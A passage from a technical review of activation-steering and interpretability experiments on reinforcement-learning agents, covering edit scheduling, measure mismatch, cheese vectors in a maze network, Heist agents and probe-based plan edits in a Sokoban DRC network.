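| | 3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Any one enough | 1 | 0.648 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | 3 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the effect of each edit by the unedited agent's chance of reaching that junction, then adding the results, gives 0.024 for the first maze and 1.944 for the second. With the edited agent's chances, both totals are 0.728. In the first maze, earlier edits lead the agent to junctions where the next edit has a large effect. In the second, earlier edits have usually already determined the outcome.

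Kakade and Langford call this difference between the two sets of states a "measure mismatch". It concerned them because a learning algorithm gathers data with the old policy and must use it to evaluate the new one. A researcher who tests an edit on recorded rollouts of the unedited agent has the same problem.

### When adding up nearly works

An agent with a weak edit mostly visits the states it would have visited anyway. If the edit in the first maze raises the probability of turning left only from 0.1 to 0.11, each single edit gains 0.0001 and the constant edit gains 0.00033, about a tenth more than the sum of the three single gains. Schulman and colleagues explain the general pattern by running the two policies with matched random draws. The sum of single effects accounts for the first time the policies choose different actions, but not for any later disagreements. If the chance of a disagreement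 at each step is small, rollouts with two disagreements are much rarer than rollouts with one.

They also prove a limit on the error. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε the largest size of any advantage. The sum then differs from the true effect by at most

4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

Long rollouts make this guarantee weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and α = 0.02, the limit is about 16ε, which is useless when the outcome is either success or failure. With α = 0.002, it is about 0.16ε. These are worst-case limits, so the actual error may be much smaller.

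A better estimate for strong edits comes from research on online marketplaces. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li et al., 2022) considers a site that tests a change on a random half of its customers. In the simplest example, the site has one home to rent, and the change makes customers slightly more likely to book it. Comparing the two groups' booking rates overestimates the effect of making the change for everyone, because each extra booking makes the home unavailable to later customers. If customers arrive at the same rate as an occupied home becomes free, and half of those who find it free book it, this estimate is about one and a half times the true effect.

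Their remedy keeps the random assignment but counts the later consequences of each treatment as well as the immediate booking. The remaining error shrinks with the square of the treatment's effect. In the three-junction mazes, the researcher would toss a coin at each junction to decide whether to apply the edit, then compare the final success rates of runs with and without the edit at that junction. The difference is 0.2 at every junction in both mazes, so the three differences add up to an estimate of 0.6. This is much closer to 0.728 than 0.024 or 1.944 is. Some error remains because the coin-toss agent has its own mix of states. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) also describes this mismatch in experiments that assign treatment at random at each step.

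### Agents with memory

The derivation assumed that the state of the world determines the agent's action probabilities. An agent with memory can stand in the same place twice and act differently. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives a way to handle this, which is to treat the next memory as part of the action. A policy with memory is then equivalent to a memoryless policy in a larger world, where each state and each action is a pair:

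xₜ = (sₜ, mₜ)

uₜ = (aₜ, mₜ₊₁)

The same identity holds with x in place of s and u in place of a. The advantage of an extended action uₜ is the expected gain from taking action aₜ, storing mₜ₊₁, and then continuing without the edit. If each step of a language-model agent is one token, the extended action is the new token plus the keys and values the model adds to its cache.

An edit at one step can have a large effect even if it changes only what the agent stores at that step, and comparing action probabilities there would miss this effect.

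When an agent has memory, the states it visits also include the memory's contents, and a constant edit can produce contents that no single edit would. In the previous section's example of a slowly fading memory, adding 1 once never brought the memory to the threshold of 5, but adding 1 seven times in a row did. The effects of the single edits are each zero and therefore sum to zero, but the constant edit changes the agent's course.

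### Comparing rollouts after they diverge

One way to measure an edit's effect is to run the agent with and without it and compare the action probabilities at each step. Until the two runs first take different actions, the difference in probabilities is due to the edit at that step and, in an agent with memory, to earlier edits. After the runs take different actions, the agents are in different places, so the difference combines the effect of the edit with the effect of location.

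This can be misleading. In the T-junction example from the first section, at the second step the agent that received a single edit is turning back, while the unedited agent is walking on towards the cheese. The plot shows a large difference at that step, even though the edit has ended and the two networks are identical.

Researchers can solve this problem by comparing both policies on the same states. They run the edited agent, save the observation and memory at each step, and pass each saved pair through the network with and without the edit. This gives an exact comparison for one extra pass per step. They should then repeat the comparison on states from the unedited agent's rollouts, because an edit may hardly change the action probabilities in ordinary states but change them a great deal in the states it leads to. Mini and colleagues' path measure for the maze agent also compares both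 networks on the same squares.

Measuring how much those differences affect the outcome takes further rollouts. Schulman and colleagues' "vine" procedure starts several short rollouts from the same saved state, each with its own first action. Using the same random numbers in all of them greatly reduces the noise in the comparison. To measure a term of the identity, a researcher can start rollouts from states that the edited agent visited, apply the edit at only the first step in half of them, and run the rest without it. Like the four-arm replay, this usually requires a simulator.

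### Treatments that vary over time

Epidemiologists encountered these problems long before researchers began editing neural networks. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986) considers workers exposed to a harmful substance over many years. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. Leaving work therefore predicts death, is partly caused by past exposure, and determines future exposure. Standard analyses can then underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for who left. Robins reanalysed records of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found increased deaths overall and from lung cancer that the standard methods had missed.

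*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024), the textbook that grew out of this work, explains that a treatment that can vary over time has no single "effect". Comparing treatment with no treatment in one month gives only the effect of that month's treatment. To define the effect of the whole course, a researcher has to compare the outcomes of two complete strategies, such as "always treat" and "never treat". With sixty monthly decisions there are 2⁶⁰ possible on-off patterns, and any pair of them defines an effect.

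A strategy is static if its timetable is set in advance, and dynamic if each intervention depends on what has happened so far. For example, a dynamic strategy might start an HIV patient on medication once the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, falls too low. Single edits, edits over a window and constant edits are all static. A gated edit is dynamic if its condition depends on what happens during the rollout.

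The performance difference identity applies to any schedule of edits. Switching an edit on and off still produces a policy, provided that the policy may depend on the step number and on whatever information the gate uses. When the edit is off, the edited and unedited policies are the same, so that step's term in the identity is zero.

The sound way to evaluate a gated edit is to compare all rollouts under the gated strategy with all rollouts under another strategy, starting from the same mazes. If an edit applies only when the agent is stuck, the rollouts with the most edits will be those in which the agent got stuck most often, probably in the hardest mazes, and they will tend to end badly even if every edit helped. Comparing rollouts by number of edits would therefore make a useful edit look harmful.

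Hernán and Robins also describe models built from the effect of a "last blip" of treatment, which is one more dose after a given history, followed by no treatment. Each term of the identity is such an effect, averaged over the histories that a constant edit produces. According to a theorem they attribute to Robins, no strategy has an effect if the single effects are zero after every possible history, including histories that already contain treatment. Testing single edits only on unedited agent rollouts therefore can't rule out an effect of the constant edit. The researcher also has to test one more edit on agents that have already been edited several times.

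### What an experimenter can avoid

Much of the difficulty in epidemiology comes from researchers not controlling the treatment. Doctors treat sicker patients more often, sometimes for reasons that nobody recorded, so treated and untreated patients differ from the start. Hernán and Robins list three conditions for estimating the effect of a strategy.

The first condition is that treated and untreated people with the same recorded history are comparable at each time. An experimenter who sets every edit by a fixed rule meets this condition, because no hidden factor influences which rollouts receive an edit. The second is that each treatment of interest has some chance of occurring after every relevant history. If a schedule is missing, the experimenter can run it in the agent's simulator. The third is that the treatment is well defined, so that the outcome observed under a strategy is the outcome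 that the strategy would produce. An edit with a stated layer, size and schedule meets this condition better than most medical treatments do. The effect of a constant edit is then the average outcome over edited rollouts minus the average over unedited rollouts.

Selecting rollouts by something the edits influenced can bias the estimated effect of those edits, even when the researcher controls them. Hernán and Robins demonstrate this with an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV, in which treatment at two times has no effect on a final health score that averages 60 under every strategy. But among people with the same CD4 count midway through, those treated both times score 8 points lower than those never treated. Early treatment raises the count, so people whose count is low despite treatment tend to have more badly damaged immune systems than people whose count is low without it.

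The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose half the mazes in a set are easy and half are hard. The unedited agent reaches the third junction in 80% of the easy mazes and 20% of the hard ones, and the edited agent always reaches it. From there, both agents succeed in 90% of easy mazes and 30% of hard ones, so the edit has no effect after that point. But among rollouts that reach the junction, the unedited agent succeeds 78% of the time and the edited agent only 60%, because half of the mazes in which the edited agent gets there are hard. Starting both agents at the third junction of the same maze, with the same memory, removes this false 18-point difference.

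## Constant edits in agents without memory

A memoryless policy stays memoryless under a constant edit, so in a maze where only the agent moves, a researcher can describe the edited agent's behaviour completely without running any episodes. The researcher places the agent on each free square in turn, passes the image through the edited network and records the action probabilities. Mini and colleagues drew the results for their maze network as a map of arrows, one per square, showing which way the agent tends to move from there.

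Two such maps, one with the edit and one without, are also enough to work out the effect of any other schedule, but only because the agent has no memory. For example, following the edited map at step 5 and the unedited map at every other step gives the effect of a single edit at step 5.

### A network with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network with the cheese always inside a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested the network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. They collected 5,239 rollouts in mazes where the cheese lay outside that block and the path to it split from the path to the top-right corner at a square they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these rollouts, and in many of the others it headed for the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training.

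The agent's direction depends partly on distance. A simple statistical model used three distances in each maze to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between them. The agent can't walk through walls, so the straight-line distance wouldn't matter if it were only trying to arrive quickly. Mini and colleagues conclude that the cheese attracts the agent more strongly when it is visually close.

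A single edit that brought the agent a few squares closer to the cheese could therefore affect the rest of the rollout, like the edit in the second section that moved an agent nearer to one of two goals.

### Replacing the channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network and picked out eleven whose high values move with the cheese. Channel 55, for instance, has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere.

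To test whether these channels influence behaviour, they replaced the activations of all eleven with those from another maze and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If the channels affected behaviour only through the cheese's location, the 11% should have been close to zero, so the channels probably have some other, weaker influence.

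The most probable action can stay the same even if the new cheese location has fully replaced the old one in the network. The new location may lie in the same direction from the decision square, or be so far away that the agent would head for the corner anyway. The 40% therefore does not measure how much of the network's information about the cheese passes through these channels.

The effect looks much smaller when averaged over a whole maze. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues calculated how far the replacement shifted the action probabilities at every free square. The average shift was 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was placed at random and 0.88% when it was in the same place in both mazes. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. In an earlier, less formal account, the team described these differences as somewhat weaker than expected and pointed out that an average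 can hide large changes at a few central squares. Most squares in a maze lie in corridors, where the same move often leads toward both the cheese and the corner. A rollout's outcome depends mainly on the few squares where the two routes split.

### Clamping a single activation

The replacement test concerns one decision at a time. To redirect the agent for a whole run, Mini and colleagues held one of the 256 activations in channel 55 at +5.5 wherever the agent went. The activation's position in the channel's grid corresponds to a region of the maze. In several example mazes, the agent ignored the real cheese and went to that region, although the researchers had changed only one activation out of 32,768.

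The clamp worked more reliably for targets near the path to the top-right corner than for targets far from it. The agent sometimes ignored the clamped location, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores the cheese. The effect also varied among the eleven channels. Mini and colleagues found that clamping an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as in channel 55, whereas clamping one in channel 42 affected behaviour only in certain parts of the maze.

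These examples are relevant to the T-junction problem from the first section because a maze has bends, which the straight arm lacked. An agent that follows a winding route to the clamped location must choose different moves at different squares under the same edit, and a constant push in one direction can't explain that. The simplest explanation is that the clamp supplies a location and the rest of the network computes the route from the image, as it does for real cheese.

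### Scoring a route one square at a time

To measure how well the clamp works across whole mazes, Mini and colleagues used the path score mentioned in the first section, which they call the normalized path probability. Their mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any target square. If that path takes n steps, through squares s₀, s₁, … with moves a₀, a₁, …, the score is

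P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so long paths don't score badly just because they are long. If the agent makes the correct move with probability 0.8 at every square, the score is 0.8 whether the path takes 4 or 40 steps.

They removed the cheese from each maze and calculated the score for every free square, moving the clamp to match each target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with the clamp in channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they raised one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. The score was higher still when they left the network unedited and placed real cheese on the target square, though they give this result as a heatmap without an average. They take the gap to mean that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the eleven channels do not cover.

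Small differences in this score can correspond to large differences in behaviour. On a ten-step path with a score of 0.647, the chance of walking straight to the target is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. With a score of 0.695, it is about 2.6%, twice as high.

The researchers calculate the score without running any rollouts. They place the agent on each square of the path, record the edited network's probabilities there, and combine them. Because the policy is memoryless, the product inside the brackets equals the probability that a real rollout would follow the path without a pause or detour. However, many rollouts reach a target less directly, and the score can't distinguish agents that nearly always arrive from agents that almost never do.

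Two hypothetical agents each face a ten-step path. The first moves forward with probability 0.65 at every square and otherwise stands still. The second always moves forward at nine of the squares. The remaining square is a junction, where it takes the correct turn with probability 0.0135 and otherwise leaves the path permanently.

| | Agent that hesitates | Agent that turns off |
|---|---|---|
| Path score | 0.65 | 0.65 |
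| Chance of walking straight to the target | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Chance of reaching the target, given enough time | 100% | 1.3% |

The score also doesn't reflect what the agent does after reaching the target. An agent that passes through the target square on its way to the corner scores the same as one that stays there, so squares near the path to the corner score well even without an edit. To account for this, Mini and colleagues divided each edited score by the unedited score for the same square. The ratio was above 1 on average at every distance from the corner path, so the clamp does raise the score on average, but the ratio doesn't measure the share of rollouts that end at the target. To find that share, a researcher would have to run the agent or calculate its movements from the full map of arrows.

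### A vector from the start square

The same study introduced an edit that requires no knowledge of individual channels. The researchers ran the network on two images of a maze, identical except that only one contained the cheese, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Both images showed the agent at the start square, in the bottom-left corner. The researchers then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step, wherever the agent was.

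At the start square itself, the result is trivial. Let c(x) be the activations when the agent is at square x and the cheese is present, and n(x) the activations without the cheese. The cheese vector is c(s) − n(s), where s is the start square. Subtracting it there gives

c(s) − [c(s) − n(s)] = n(s)

These are exactly the activations the network would have had with no cheese in the maze, so the action probabilities must also be the same. At any other square, write d(x) = c(x) − n(x) for the change that the cheese makes to the activations. Subtracting the vector then gives

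c(x) − d(s) = n(x) + [d(x) − d(s)]

The bracketed term is the error from measuring the vector at one position and using it at another. It is zero if the cheese changes the activations the same way wherever the agent stands. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, so only the results away from the start square are evidence about the network.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. The network's structure may explain why one measurement worked throughout the maze. Its convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image, and Mini and colleagues note that activations at this depth depend mostly on the part of the maze they correspond to. The agent's movements should therefore change d(x) very little while it is far from the cheese. The error from reusing one measurement should be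 largest when the agent is close to the cheese.

The map of arrows after the subtraction matched the map with the cheese removed in only some mazes, so the subtraction doesn't simply hide the cheese from the agent. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's movements somewhat incoherent, so not every disturbance of that size makes it avoid the cheese.

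Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector affects whether the network registers cheese at a particular place. Subtracting the vector would then remove that signal, while adding it would have little effect because the network already registers the cheese. On this view, the edit changes the network's information about the maze but not its attraction to cheese.

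Turner, another member of the team, found a second vector with the opposite pattern. He compared a normal maze with a version that had an extra passage leading to the extreme top-right corner, again with the agent at the start. Adding the resulting vector at every step drew the agent to the top right, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

Turner also varied the vector's strength. In one maze, adding half the vector had little effect and adding all of it had a strong one. Adding five times the vector changed little more, and at twenty times the agent mostly tried to move down or left wherever it was. The vector from that maze worked in some others, though in one of them it seemed to push the agent "up and then right" without bringing it all the way to the corner. A vector from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one. In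 these cases the edit behaved more like a direction or a fixed location that happened to match the corner in the original maze than like the goal of reaching the corner.

When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the agent showed both changes. He argued that if two images could yield a usable vector in a network not trained to accept such edits, pairs of prompts might yield one in a language model. The team began testing the idea on GPT-2.

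### When both routes begin with the same observation

The cheese vector depends on a contrast that exists before the agent acts, because the researchers changed the image. A researcher who can't suitably change the image might instead compare runs that turned out differently, such as runs that took different routes. Poupart and colleagues show how this can fail in a memoryless agent.

Their gridworld from the first section has three rows and three columns. The agent starts at the left of the middle row and the goal is at the right. The square between them is blocked, so the agent must go around it through the top or bottom row. The activations at the start square are the same for both routes, so their contrast there is zero.

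The usual contrastive method produces a nonzero vector because it averages over every step of each run, including those after the split, when the agent is in the top row in one group of runs and in the bottom row in the other. The average therefore reflects where the agent went after choosing, not what made it choose. There is no reason to expect adding this vector to favour going up at the start. If it has the same effect as being in the top row, it might well favour going right, as the agent usually does there, but that way is blocked at the start.

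Poupart and colleagues build their own vector, which they call policy gradient steering, from the actions:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

The last factor is a gradient, the direction in which to change the activation h to make the network more likely to take action a after observation o. G is the run's score, +1 for reaching the goal by the top row and −1 for reaching it by the bottom row, and b is a baseline, such as the average score. At the start square, runs that went up contribute the direction that makes "up" more likely, and runs that went down contribute the reverse of the direction that makes "down" more likely. The two directions differ even though the activations are the same.

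They also tested two other methods that learn from activations. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the two groups of runs apart, then changes the activations to alter the classifier's output. The other method comes from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which compares successful and failed robot runs. The table gives the share of runs that took the top route when each edit was meant to steer them there. The researchers fitted the edits once to a set of rollouts and once to two demonstrations, one for each route.

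| | Fitted to rollouts | Fitted to two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average difference in activations | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Retraining the weights | 0.86 | 0.78 |

None of the three activation-based methods did clearly better than a random vector. The average difference moved the agent slightly away from the top route, though by less than the variation between repeated fits.

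Comparing activations over time can mislead in the same way when used as evidence that an edit worked. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* tracks a robot's activations through rollouts in which they are edited. When the robot succeeded, its activations stayed close to the average of earlier successes throughout. When it failed, they moved only partway towards that average or returned to the average of earlier failures. The paper takes this as evidence that these activation patterns are linked to carrying out the task. But a succeeding robot also receives images of a task going well, so its activations would resemble those of earlier successes whatever caused the success.

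Choosing the right moment to measure still leaves open when to apply the edit. Policy gradient steering averages its gradients into one vector and adds it at every step, including steps where the push is unhelpful. Poupart and colleagues list the average action probabilities at each square for the version fitted to two demonstrations, and the drawback is visible along the top route.

| Square | Correct move | Probability without edit | Probability with edit |
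|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Up | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Top left | Right | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Top middle | Right | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Top right | Down | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The edit makes "up" more likely at the start, where it is useful, and also at the top-right square, where the agent needs to go down. At that square, the probability of choosing "up", which the outer wall blocks, rises from 0.05 to 0.19. A blocked move leaves the agent in place, so its average time there rises from about 1.1 steps to 1.3.

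These probabilities also give a rough estimate for a schedule that Poupart and colleagues did not test, in which the edit applies only at the first step. The agent goes up with probability 0.73 and down with probability 0.19, and otherwise it stays at the start and chooses again without the edit. It rarely turns back once it has left. It would take the top route about 76% of the time, compared with about 79% for the constant edit by the same calculation. The single edit would produce nearly all of the change in route without causing a delay at the far corner, because one choice determines the route. In a maze with several decision squares on the way to the target, the unedited network would make the later choices if the edit ended after the first.

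Poupart and colleagues also edited a chess network and teams of simulated football players. The chess test scored one move per puzzle, so it did not measure how well the edited network plays a whole game. For football, they scored full matches. They set several kinds of adjustment to change one team's action probabilities at each step by about the same amount, 0.10 to 0.12 in KL divergence, but the team's passing differed greatly depending on the adjustment. The unedited team attempted about 13 passes per match. It attempted 64 with policy gradient steering, 18 with a random vector and 10 after retraining, although the numbers varied widely between matches.

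### Activations that change as the game proceeds

In the maze game, the target stays the same throughout a run. In 2026, a master's student at the University of Cape Town extended the work to Heist, a game where the target keeps changing. The agent has to collect up to three keys, first blue, then green, then red, and open the matching locks before it can reach a gem. The student trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, until it played Heist almost perfectly.

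The student first examined how activations differ between targets. In a T-shaped maze, the student recorded one walk and made four versions of the image at every step, each with a different object at the end of the arm. The agent's position was the same in all four versions, so it could not explain differences in activations. This avoids the problem in the gridworld, where the two groups of runs differed mainly in the agent's position.

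The maze network had separate channels for the cheese, but the Heist network used the same channels for all the objects, at different activation levels. In two of its layers, the average activations for different objects rose and fell together over the walk, with correlations of about 0.96 and 0.93, but stayed a roughly constant distance apart.

The levels also shift during an ordinary game. In one channel of a late layer, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects, with a jump at each collection. Values were strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and rose almost to zero around each object once the agent had taken it. The student saw this pattern by following the activations over complete games, since a single image would have shown only a negative channel.

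This suggested an unusually simple edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The student tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where the agent could go directly to any of the four objects.

| Number added in the late layer | Most common target | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key | 52% |

According to the student, raising the activations imitates a later stage of the game, when the agent has already taken the blue key and green comes next. This explanation fits the result at +4.8 but not the one at −5.8, because lowering the activations should imitate an earlier stage, and nothing comes before the blue key. The student could only speculate about the cause. The effect also depends on the layer. Adding 0.30 in an earlier layer sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs, while steering it to the gem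 worked best in the first layer, with a success rate of 50%. The student found it hard to predict which number would lead to which object.

If the level of activation indicates the stage of the game, the meaning of a constant additive edit must change during the game. For example, in the channel that rises from −12.6 to −0.8, adding 4.8 at the start gives −7.8, a level the channel would normally reach partway through. Adding 4.8 at the end gives +4.0, which is higher than the channel's average at any point in the unedited game. A clamp at −7.8 would hold the level at one stage throughout, but the network would then no longer register that the agent had collected anything. The cross-shaped maze does not test this difference, because the score there depends only on the agent's first target.

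In another experiment, the student clamped activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. Zero is close to the value the network produces around objects the agent has already taken. If negative values mark where the agent still has to go, the clamp should make a region look finished to the agent. In the cross-shaped maze, the agent went to the unclamped part in 100% of tests, even though nothing blocked its way to the others. When the student moved the objects around, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whatever they contained. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

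This is stronger evidence about how the network normally works than some of the other edits provide. The student also tried clamping single channels to high values at one location, as Mini and colleagues had done. This could redirect the agent, but most of the values that worked were far above the 99.9th percentile of the network's normal activations. The student warns that such edits may exploit connections in the weights that the network doesn't use in ordinary play. Even adding one number to a whole layer, which reliably affects the agent, may not work through the mechanism the network uses to choose its targets. The student also tried steering the agent towards or away from a particular object, as Mini and colleagues did, but found this much less effective in Heist than adding one number to a whole layer.

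## Edits to the carried state of a Sokoban-playing network

A constant edit can redirect a memoryless agent for a whole run, but once the edit stops, the network responds to each observation exactly as it did before. The Sokoban network from the first section carries state from step to step, so an edit to that state could still affect the agent's moves after the edit stops. Those later moves are therefore evidence about what the network stores.

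### Three ticks per step

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) with three recurrent layers. Each layer has a cell state and a hidden state, as in an LSTM, but both keep the layout of the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through these layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Every layer receives the board at every tick, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first.

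An edit at the start of a step goes through nine layers of computation before the agent moves. Each layer passes information between neighbouring squares, so a change at one square can alter the state several squares away within the same step. The network therefore has some time to rework its plan before acting, even after a single edit.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read future moves from the cell state one square at a time. One probe predicts which direction the agent will next push a box off a given square, or that it never will. Another predicts how the agent will next step onto the square. The predictions for the whole board, drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. If the agent has to stand still for the first five steps, the arrows predict its later moves increasingly well over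 those fifteen ticks.

However, a probe can read a plan from a network's activations even if the network does not store the plan between steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a memoryless network on Sokoban, and a probe on its activations predicted box movements with an F1 score of 84.5, close to the 86.4 they obtained for the DRC on harder levels. The memoryless network computes its plan from scratch for each image. Unlike the DRC's plan, its plan did not improve over successive steps.

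### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows affect behaviour in levels that have a short solution and a long one. In some levels, the agent can take either of two paths to the region with the boxes and targets. In others, three boxes start next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along either of two routes. Without edits, the agent takes the short option. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it, for 200 levels per type.

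Their edit adds a probe's vector w for the desired answer to the 32 cell-state values g at a square:

g′ = g + w

The intervention combined two such edits on different schedules. One added the "never" vector to every square of the short route at every step of the rollout. The other added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route at each step, but only until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

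The table gives the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route, averaged over five trained probes or five random vectors of similar length.

| Edited layer | Agent route, trained probes | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

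The random vectors did surprisingly well on agent routes. Their results had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some must have redirected the agent far more often than others. Repeating a strong disturbance along the short route at every step may sometimes be enough to keep the agent off it, whatever the disturbance represents. The box-route result in layer 3 is more convincing because random vectors almost never produced it.

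These results show that the network uses the edited values to choose its route, but not that it stored the new route, because the "never" edit marked the short route again at every step. Repeated additions can also build up in a carried state, so the marks may have grown stronger during the level.

The direction edit gives more evidence about storage because it ends early. Bush and colleagues also tested the direction edit without the "never" edit, so the network ran unedited after the first move onto the long route. Success fell for both types of level, but much more for agent routes than for box routes. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path mainly by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes in some other way.

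The rules of Sokoban could also explain the difference. An agent that takes one step onto the wrong path can step back, but it can't pull a box, so to undo a push it has to walk round to the other side, if there is room. The board may therefore keep the box on the long route after the edit ends. The four-arm replay from the second section could measure how much of the effect comes from the board and how much from the network's memory.

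Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones made the agent less likely to follow the long route, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Adding arrows on the second and third squares of the long route helped when the edit was weak and hurt when it was strong. The edits for all the arrows stopped once the agent or box had passed the first square, so the arrows on the second and third squares could help only through what the network had already computed or stored.

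### Edits that make a level solvable

Bush and colleagues also used edits to improve the agent's play. They built 200 levels in which a box stands at the entrance to a corridor, beside a target. Pushing the box onto that target blocks the corridor, so the agent can't reach another box at the far end. The unedited agent failed all 200 levels, but it solved the vast majority when it had several extra steps to compute before moving.

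Edits could replace some of that extra computation. The researchers marked the agent's future step into the corridor, the push that would move the first box out of the way, or both. They repeated these edits at every tick until the box moved. The agent then needed no further edits to solve levels it had always failed before.

In layer 2, marking the agent's step worked very well, but marking the push did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, marking the push worked much better than marking the step. A researcher who tested only one layer could have wrongly concluded that one of the two arrows has no influence.

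In these levels, the agent did not undo the imposed move after release. This is weak evidence that the network stored the plan, because the move was correct and an agent that replanned from the changed board would also have gone into the corridor. To test whether the network keeps an imposed plan, researchers have to impose one it would not otherwise choose.

### Forcing a single move

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own DRC on difficult standard levels, where a plan may have to reach dozens of moves ahead. They used the one-sided clamp from the first section. For a state h, a probe direction p and a target reading α, it is

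h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) × p / ‖p‖²

Here h·p is the probe's current reading, and the edit is the smallest change to h that raises that reading to α. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions and for "never" to zero.

Each application of the clamp adds only what is missing, so if the network retains the whole edit, the next application along p changes nothing. The addition that Bush and colleagues used instead raises the reading by the same amount every time, even if the state has kept the previous addition.

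Taufeeque and colleagues edited the state at the square of a box or the agent and checked only whether the agent's next move changed to match. It did in 49.3% of cases for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. The network often failed to follow the edit when the new direction would have jammed a box against a wall, so the researchers also calculated a best-case score. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a mistake. This score was 82.5% for the box probe and 20.7% for the agent probe.

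The best-case score counts an edit as successful if any of three attempts works, so it would be higher than the single-attempt score even if jammed boxes caused none of the failures. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.493, at least one of three would succeed with probability 1 − 0.507³, or about 87%. The same calculation for the agent probe gives 20%. The higher scores therefore don't confirm the jammed-box explanation, but they do show that the researchers could usually force some change in where a box went next.

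### When the edit stops

Once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped making the network follow a poor plan, it usually formed and followed a better one. They don't report how often this happened, but they show two small levels in which the timing is clear.

One level has two equally good paths. The unedited agent walks right for three steps, then turns back and goes left. When the researchers used the agent probe to mark the right-hand path on the first step only, the agent followed that path to the end. When they marked the left-hand path on the first step, the agent went left without the detour.

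The other level is almost empty. The researchers used the box probe to impose a roundabout route for the first four steps, and the agent followed it. At the fifth step, when the edit was no longer applied, the network computed a shorter path and abandoned the rest of the imposed route.

The one-step edit had a longer effect than the four-step edit. The main difference seems to be whether the network had a better alternative. In the two-path level, the agent's position may have helped keep it on the right-hand path, which is the shorter one after one step to the right. But the unedited agent turned back after three steps to the right, so position alone does not explain why the edited agent stayed on that path. The edit probably had a lasting effect on the network's memory, although this is only one level.

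The edit was also released at the fifth step, when the network may have been about to revise its plan anyway. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching any box. Most of these loops start within the first five steps, and the plan, as measured by the probes, improves faster during loops than at other times. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. Releasing the same edit later, when the plan has settled, would show whether the timing matters.

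### Why the network drops a poor plan

One possible explanation is that the network recomputes its plan from the board. It receives the board as input at every tick, so a new plan can start from the current positions of the boxes and targets. In examples from Bush and colleagues, the network found a new route after a wall appeared across the old one.

When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, the DRC switched to that route in three of five examples and kept the longer one in the other two. They suggest that it treats some routes as complete and stops searching. A memoryless network would plan as if the wall had never been there, because it would have no record of the old route. These hand-built examples can't show how often the DRC keeps an old plan, but they do show that it doesn't always recompute its plan from the current board alone.

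Taufeeque and colleagues offer another explanation for what happens when the edit stops. Their edit changes only the state at the square that the box or agent currently occupies, so the state at other squares still contains the old plan, which contradicts the edit and could restore the old direction.

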